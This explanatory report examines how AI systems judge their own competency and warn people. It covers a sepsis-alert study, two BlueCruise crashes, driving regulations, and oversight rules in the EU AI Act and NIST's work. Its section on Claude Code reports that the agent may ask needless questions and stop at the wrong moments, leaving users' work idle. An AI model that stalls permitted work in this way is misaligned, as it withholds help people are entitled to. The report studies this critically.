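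The nurse can reply that no infection is suspected, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. The hospital sent alerts to nurses because they open charts often, while a doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and not see an alert in time. As in the earlier ward example, up to an hour may still pass before the software processes a new measurement, and nobody sees the alert until someone opens the chart.

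The two departments produced an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses said they would notify a doctor in about 55% of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without replying. These proportions stayed similar for five months, so there was no sign of alarm fatigue at this volume.

Besides the check for unfamiliar cases, other rules also kept the number of alerts low. The software sent no alert if staff had already started the standard sepsis treatment, and a reply silenced further alerts about the patient for 8 or 12 hours. The Sepsis Watch model at Duke University Hospital identified about seven high-risk patients a day, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. That is close to COMPOSER's rate of nearly eight alerts a day across two departments.

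According to the published description, nurses see an alert only when the risk score is high. If they see no alert, the patient's risk could be low, or COMPOSER could have made no prediction. The competency assessment determines which alerts nurses receive but does not show them which patients the model cannot assess.

To estimate the alert's effect, Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. They used a statistical model to predict what would have happened without the alert, taking account of the season, patient numbers, age, other illnesses and several other factors:

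| Outcome for patients with sepsis | Before | Expected without the alert | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended tests and treatments | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

All the differences between expected and actual results were statistically significant except the last. The reduction in deaths was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives.

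More than half of that reduction, 1.1 points, comes from the statistical model's prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen. The observed rate fell by 0.8 points. A rise is plausible because the alert ran from December to April and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter, but nobody can observe how large it would have been.

The estimate of 22 lives saved also looks high given the number of alerts. There were about 1,120 alerts over the 145 days. In earlier tests at the same threshold, about 20% of alerts were correct, which would mean about 225 correct alerts. If each concerned a different patient and those patients had the expected death rate of 11.4%, about 26 of them would have died without the alert. The alerts would have had to prevent 22 of those 26 deaths.

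The alerts may have been correct more often in live use than in the tests, or they may have concerned sicker patients. The project could also have helped patients who never triggered an alert. Preparation began about six months before the launch and included training for nurses, who kept getting feedback afterwards. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alert may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. The true effect could also be near the lower end of the interval, about three lives.

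The way the study identified sepsis may also have distorted the results. A patient counted only if staff had taken a blood culture and given antibiotics for at least four days, and the alert encouraged both. If it led staff to test and treat more people with mild infections, the death rate among "sepsis patients" would fall even if no one was saved. The number of sepsis patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but winter could explain this, and patients were about as sick at diagnosis as before.

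Both hospitals gave more patients the full set of recommended care, but deaths fell significantly at only one. Patients got antibiotics sooner when a nurse promised to notify a doctor. However, nurses probably made this promise for the patients who looked most ill, and doctors might have treated those patients quickly anyway.

The study is reasonable evidence that the whole project improved care, and weaker evidence that it saved lives. It cannot show how much the check for unfamiliar cases contributed, because no group received alerts from a version without it. Boussina and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of 142 patients in which a different machine-learning model reduced deaths, so the benefit may not depend on such a check.

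They did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. They monitor the model for outdated results by checking that its input data stay within the usual range and measuring its accuracy every two weeks. The model had not needed retraining by the time of the study.

### Seconds before two crashes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 that involved BlueCruise, Ford's system for hands-free driving on certain highways. BlueCruise steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In both crashes, a Ford hit a stationary car at night without braking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) sets out how much warning the drivers had:

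| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 75 mph (120 km/h) | 72 mph (117 km/h) |
| Time for which the stopped car was in view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds at most |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Collision warning | No record | Requested in the last 0.2 seconds |
| Driver's state in the last 5 seconds, according to the car | Attentive | Attentive |

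None of these warnings assessed the car's competency. The alerts to look at the road came from a camera that tracked the driver's eyes, and the collision warning depended on the car detecting the hazard, which it was bad at.

In San Antonio, the second alert left the driver enough time to act. In the last five seconds, he kept looking back at the screen that showed his route and watched the road for a second at most. The camera system gave an alert after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. He could therefore look away almost all the time without triggering an alert.

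The Philadelphia driver was drunk and probably looking at a phone held above the steering wheel, but the camera registered her as watching the road. The NTSB wants Ford's system to recognise phones in the driver's line of sight and to add up short distractions over a longer period.

The Philadelphia crash closely resembles the earlier time-budget example, in which a driver needed 3 seconds to take over and 2 to manoeuvre. With the stopped car in view for 5 seconds, no time remained for sensing, assessing and displaying. At the work zone's 45 mph limit, the car would have been in view for 7.9 seconds, leaving almost 3 seconds for those steps. Another car had swerved out of the way shortly beforehand, so the stopped car may actually have been in view for less than 5 seconds.

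The Ford detected the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before impact. Its confidence in the detection was 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5. The system requested a collision warning 0.2 seconds before impact, but the records do not show whether the driver received it. The warning would have come too late to help, since drivers in a simulator study that the NTSB cites took an average of 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking away.

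Ford knew about the weakness long before the car reached either hazard. Above 65 mph, the cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles that it has not detected moving. The separate emergency braking system nominally works at any speed, but Ford told the NTSB it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary car in conditions like these. The car allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, but the owner's manual does not explain the 65 mph limit.

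Engineers had therefore already made the useful assessment. A car could apply it by checking its own speed, which takes almost no computation. But a warning shown above 65 mph would be on for much of a highway journey, and drivers might soon stop noticing it. Limiting hands-free driving to speeds at which the car can respond to stopped vehicles would be more reliable, because it would not depend on the driver reading a message. The NTSB recommends that official guidelines cover maximum speeds based on what a system can do.

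At high speed, Ford's system ignores stationary vehicles because its sensors can mistake signs and bridges for cars, and braking suddenly for a bridge could cause a crash behind. A false warning is less dangerous than false braking, so designers can issue warnings at a lower level of confidence, as Ford did. Even with this lower standard, the warning in Philadelphia came too late.

Because stopped cars are rare, drivers are also less likely to notice them. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people watched brief clips of driving. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed 57% of them. A driver who has used hands-free mode for months without trouble has similar reasons not to expect a hazard.

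Two crashes cannot show how often warnings work, because if a driver heeded an alert and steered around a stopped car, there would be no crash to investigate. The records are incomplete even for these crashes. The San Antonio car did not save the data that would have shown whether it requested a collision warning. Ford learned of that crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

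### A coding agent that stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. One analysis covers 500,000 sessions and compares how often the agent stopped to ask a question with how often users interrupted it. Both increased with task complexity, but the agent's questions increased faster. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

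The most common reasons were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
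| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Stopping to ask is only indirect evidence that the agent can assess its own competency. None of its five most common reasons for stopping is a judgement that it will probably fail. The closest is to request access when it cannot continue without help. When the agent offers the user a choice between two designs, it may be able to build either.

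The comparison of rates also does not measure whether the questions were useful. An agent that asked at random, but more often on hard tasks, could produce the same pattern. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it stops. In the earlier test of agents' confidence, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates halfway through a task barely helped to tell successes from failures.

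Users' interruptions may be more revealing. In nearly a third of them, users supplied missing context or corrected the agent, and in some of those cases the agent should perhaps have asked first. The records do not show how many mistakes neither the user nor the agent noticed.

The value of an agent's question depends on whether the user is there to answer it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so many users are probably still watching when the agent stops. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If a user leaves an agent alone for half an hour and it stops after two minutes to ask a needless question, it sits idle for the other 28 minutes.

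Asking a person first matters most when an action cannot be undone. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking for approval only before these actions would interrupt people far less often than asking before every action.

Experienced users rely on the agent more. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more turns, about 9% compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic considers this a sign that they are actively monitoring the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes them as not intervening "much more often". The rate nearly doubles, but the increase is only about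 four percentage points. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely give it more freedom. It also used Claude to classify the tasks, stops and interruptions, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying records by hand. The company discloses these limits. Its findings are reasonable evidence of how often the agent stops, but much weaker evidence that it stops when it should.

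### Separating the assessment from everything else

The main problem is that organisations usually introduce an assessment along with other changes, and better records alone would not solve it. The San Diego hospitals trained their nurses and added a way to message doctors from the alert. At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The product was improving and employees were gaining experience over the same months, so the company cannot attribute either change to better-timed questions.

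A randomised trial would separate these influences, but it could take years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 11.4% to 9.5%, researchers would need about 4,000 sepsis patients with the alert and 4,000 without it. At about eight patients a day, the two San Diego departments would take nearly three years to treat that many. Testing COMPOSER with and without its check for unfamiliar cases would probably take longer, since the difference in deaths would be smaller. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the San Diego study, notes that few medical AI models reach randomised trials and even fewer show a meaningful benefit to patients in them.

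Smaller tests could still answer part of the question. Before COMPOSER launched in San Diego, doctors reviewed its results in a "silent" trial in which nurses received no alerts. A hospital could silently run two versions, one with the check and one without, and count how many false alarms and correct warnings the check removes. This would take weeks rather than years and would not affect anyone's care, but it would not show whether patients live longer.

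Ford already records attention alerts and eye movements from a random selection of cars. Those data could show how often drivers look up after an alert and how soon they look away again, including on the many journeys that end safely. For a coding agent, a developer could choose some of the agent's questions at random and let a copy of the agent continue without an answer while the user considers each one. The copy's success rate would show whether the questions are mostly unnecessary or the agent is stopping at the right moments.

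## What laws, standards and official guidance require

A legal duty to monitor an AI system may require a manufacturer to study records from its products over months, or a product to warn its user within seconds.

These duties reveal different problems. Suppose a car's software misreads a rare road layout once every 100,000 kilometres. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would encounter the problem about once in seven years, so one car's history would hardly reveal it. A manufacturer with 10,000 such cars on the road could find about 29 cases a week. But that finding will help a driver who reaches the layout tonight only if engineers have already turned it into a rule that the car applies. Ford, for example, knew that its cruise control had a weakness with stationary cars, but had not limited the speed of hands-free driving to account for this.

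### When a car must hand back control

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) details the duty to warn within seconds. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but a version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

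While the system is on, it performs the whole driving task, and the driver may be using the car's screen for something else. Separate UN rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, cover driver assistance systems such as BlueCruise and require the driver to keep supervising both the assistance system and the road.

Under United Nations Regulation 157, an automated driving system must check itself continuously for failures and to confirm how far its sensors can see. One example of confirming that range is detecting at least one object at or beyond the declared range since the car started. That detection alone would not show how far the sensors could see if fog came down later.

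However, the system must adjust its top speed to the current conditions and the state of its sensors. Up to that speed, it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h, not counting reaction time. If rain cut its sensors' range to 80 metres, the car would have to slow to about 100 km/h. The NTSB recommended this kind of limit after the BlueCruise crashes.

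When the system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", which tells the driver to take over. The main time limits are:

| Situation | What the system must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| The driver leaves the seat | Issue a transition demand | After more than 1 second |
| A planned event, such as a motorway exit | Issue a transition demand | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over |
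| An unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather | Issue a transition demand | On detecting it |
| The driver has not responded | Strengthen the warning, with vibration if the car is moving | At most 4 seconds after the demand |
| The driver still has not responded | Begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stop | At least 10 seconds after the demand |
| A severe failure | May begin that manoeuvre | Immediately |

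The driver has at least 10 seconds to respond, counted from the start of the demand, so this minimum does not limit how long the assessment beforehand may take. The phrase "on detecting it" doesn't set a limit either. A system that took five seconds to recognise roadworks could still meet every handover time in the table, although other provisions require it to leave enough time for a safe transition and to avoid foreseeable, preventable collisions.

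A car that stayed at 130 km/h for those 10 seconds would travel 361 metres before the manoeuvre began. It would need another 163 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared, the deceleration that the regulation aims not to exceed. The demand would therefore have to come more than 500 metres before a motorway exit. The system may slow down during the 10 seconds, which would shorten the distance.

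In the earlier time-budget example, the car was only 6 seconds from the hazard, so a driver with 10 seconds to respond could not be relied on to avoid it. Regulation 157 addresses this by requiring the system to act without waiting for the driver. If a collision is imminent while the system is on, the system must brake or steer to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The system must also keep checking that the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking and head movement, must each have shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If they have not, the system gives a warning, and if the warning lasts for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. If a driver fell asleep just after passing the checks, 55 seconds could pass before the car began to stop, even if it started the manoeuvre as early as the rules allow. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 2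 kilometres in that time. The system keeps driving throughout, but a check this slow would be dangerous in a car that relied on the driver to spot hazards.

### What the driver must see

The regulation requires the car to signal whether the system is on, failures that affect the system's ability to meet the requirements, transition demands and several manoeuvres. It does not require a probability of success or any other measure of confidence. In normal driving, the driver learns only that the system is on. If the driver tries to switch it on in unsuitable conditions, the car must at least show that the system is unavailable.

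A simple signal makes sense for someone who isn't watching the road. A driver watching a film would probably not notice a figure falling from 98% to 68%, and would not know what to do about it. The pilots in the icing experiment benefited from a continually updated display, but they were flying the aircraft and had to choose how to respond. The United Nations text also requires the car to suspend entertainment and other unrelated activities on its own screens as soon as it issues a transition demand, though the driver's phone could still be a distraction.

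Much of the assessment behind these signals takes place before anyone drives the car. The manufacturer must declare the types of situation in which the system will ask the driver to take over, and show the approval authorities' testers that the system meets the safety requirements. During use, the system has to recognise those situations, which takes far less computing than working out from scratch whether it can handle them.

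### Deriving a deadline from the hazard

Engineers can set a deadline for responding to a problem by calculating how soon it could cause harm if nothing were done. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the "fault-tolerant time interval" as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. The car must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that time.

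Suppose a steering fault makes a car drift sideways at half a metre a second, and the car is 40 centimetres from the next lane, so the interval is 0.8 seconds. If the car needs 0.5 seconds to correct its steering, it has at most 0.3 seconds to detect the fault. In a narrower lane, with 20 centimetres to spare, the interval would be 0.4 seconds and no detector would be fast enough. The designers would need a quicker correction or a way to limit the drift.

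The method needs some adapting for machine learning, because a network can misjudge an unfamiliar scene even when nothing has broken. The interval could instead start when conditions move outside those the system can handle. It is harder to identify that moment than to identify when an electrical fault occurs, so engineers would have to estimate it cautiously.

Regulation 157 uses similar reasoning for a slower car that cuts in ahead. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, the time to collision is more than:

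v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared. The first term is the shortest time to collision at which braking at that rate can still prevent a crash. The other 0.35 seconds give the system time to respond. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, so the system has at least 1.07 seconds to recognise the danger and start braking.

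| Difference in speed | Time to collision above which the system must avoid a crash |
|---|---|
| 5 metres a second | 0.77 seconds |
| 10 metres a second | 1.18 seconds |
| 20 metres a second | 2.02 seconds |

A driver looking at a screen could not notice a warning, understand it and take over in any of these times. The formula therefore sets a deadline for the machine's own response, not for informing a person.

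### The driving rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted an international framework for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the framework's common safety requirements and shared method for validating vehicles.

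The framework consists of two texts, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. One is a global technical regulation, which members such as the United States can adopt into their own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that a country can decline if it gives written reasons. The other, Regulation 185, is for countries that use the UN system of vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

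These texts rely less on fixed numbers than Regulation 157 does. In a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its "safety case" and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

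According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the UN's global regulation by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, some automated driving systems rely on a "fallback user", who must take over when asked. Such a system must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state.

China's new mandatory standard requires cars that rely on a fallback user to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre if that person fails to take over. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

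### Laws and guidance beyond driving

The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" uses of AI in many fields but largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own rules. Three of its articles bear on competency assessment:

- Article 14 requires designs that let people oversee a system effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limitations, notice unexpected performance, override its output and stop it.
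- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions.
- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring a warning during use, but it sets no deadline and does not specify a confidence display. A provider could argue that a stop button, training and clear instructions are enough. The accuracy figure under Article 15 may be no more useful in a particular case than the search robot's plain display, which always showed 95%. Article 72 requires monitoring over months or years. A hospital program could fully meet this requirement without warning a nurse that today's patient is unlike those in its training data.

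The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Courts and regulators have therefore had little chance to decide what effective oversight means when a person has only seconds to act.

The EU's aviation safety agency has published guidance on machine learning that covers monitoring whether a system is within its operating limits and informing the crew when it is not. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. This request does not create any requirements, though it may lead to some later.

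The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also studied monitoring, without imposing a duty to monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in total. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The categories describe what to measure but not how soon a user should learn the result.

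How often to monitor was still an open question. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether monitoring should be scheduled by date, triggered by events or both. Event-triggered monitoring would resemble the robot that ran a full assessment only after a surprise, but over weeks rather than seconds.

Rao and colleagues also report that correct answers for comparison are often late, expensive or unavailable, and a legal deadline could not make them arrive sooner. A rule that requires rapid monitoring therefore needs to specify whether that means measuring errors or checking for unfamiliar inputs, which can be done without those answers.

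### Whether the law should fix a number

The main argument for fixed numbers is that an inspector can test them. A car breaks Regulation 157 if it starts its minimum-risk manoeuvre 9 seconds after a transition demand when there is no severe failure, and an inspector can prove this with a stopwatch. The same regulation requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but whether a car met that requirement is much easier to dispute. Fixed numbers also stop a manufacturer from gaining an advantage by giving drivers less time than its competitors do.

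A time limit that suits one task may be wrong for another. Ten seconds is too long for a driver about to hit a stopped car, and unnecessarily strict for a sepsis alert that leaves staff several hours to act. Participants in the NIST workshops similarly found that measures designed for one use often did not suit another.

A deadline alone can also encourage bad warnings. A developer could meet a one-second limit by replacing an accurate assessment with a crude one, or by issuing a warning at the slightest doubt. Any rule on speed would also need to limit misses and false alarms, measured under the conditions in which people will use the system.

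Regulators can avoid some of these problems by specifying how to calculate a deadline instead of setting the deadline itself. The cut-in formula gives a different deadline for each difference in speed, yet testers can check all of them on a track. For a hospital alert, a regulator could require the developer to state the latest time at which treatment would still help, and to show that staff see at least 95% of correct warnings before then. Hospitals where staff respond more slowly would have to run the program more often or send its alerts differently.

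Safety cases allow this kind of reasoning, but they depend more on their reviewers. A manufacturer might argue for a 4-second handover using tests on alert young drivers, and a reviewer would have to notice that the tests left out older or distracted drivers. A fixed minimum of 10 seconds would at least rule out that argument.

The new driving rules may still change. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request to let the drafting group prepare amendments to both texts. Regulators could therefore add numerical limits later if safety cases prove too hard to compare.
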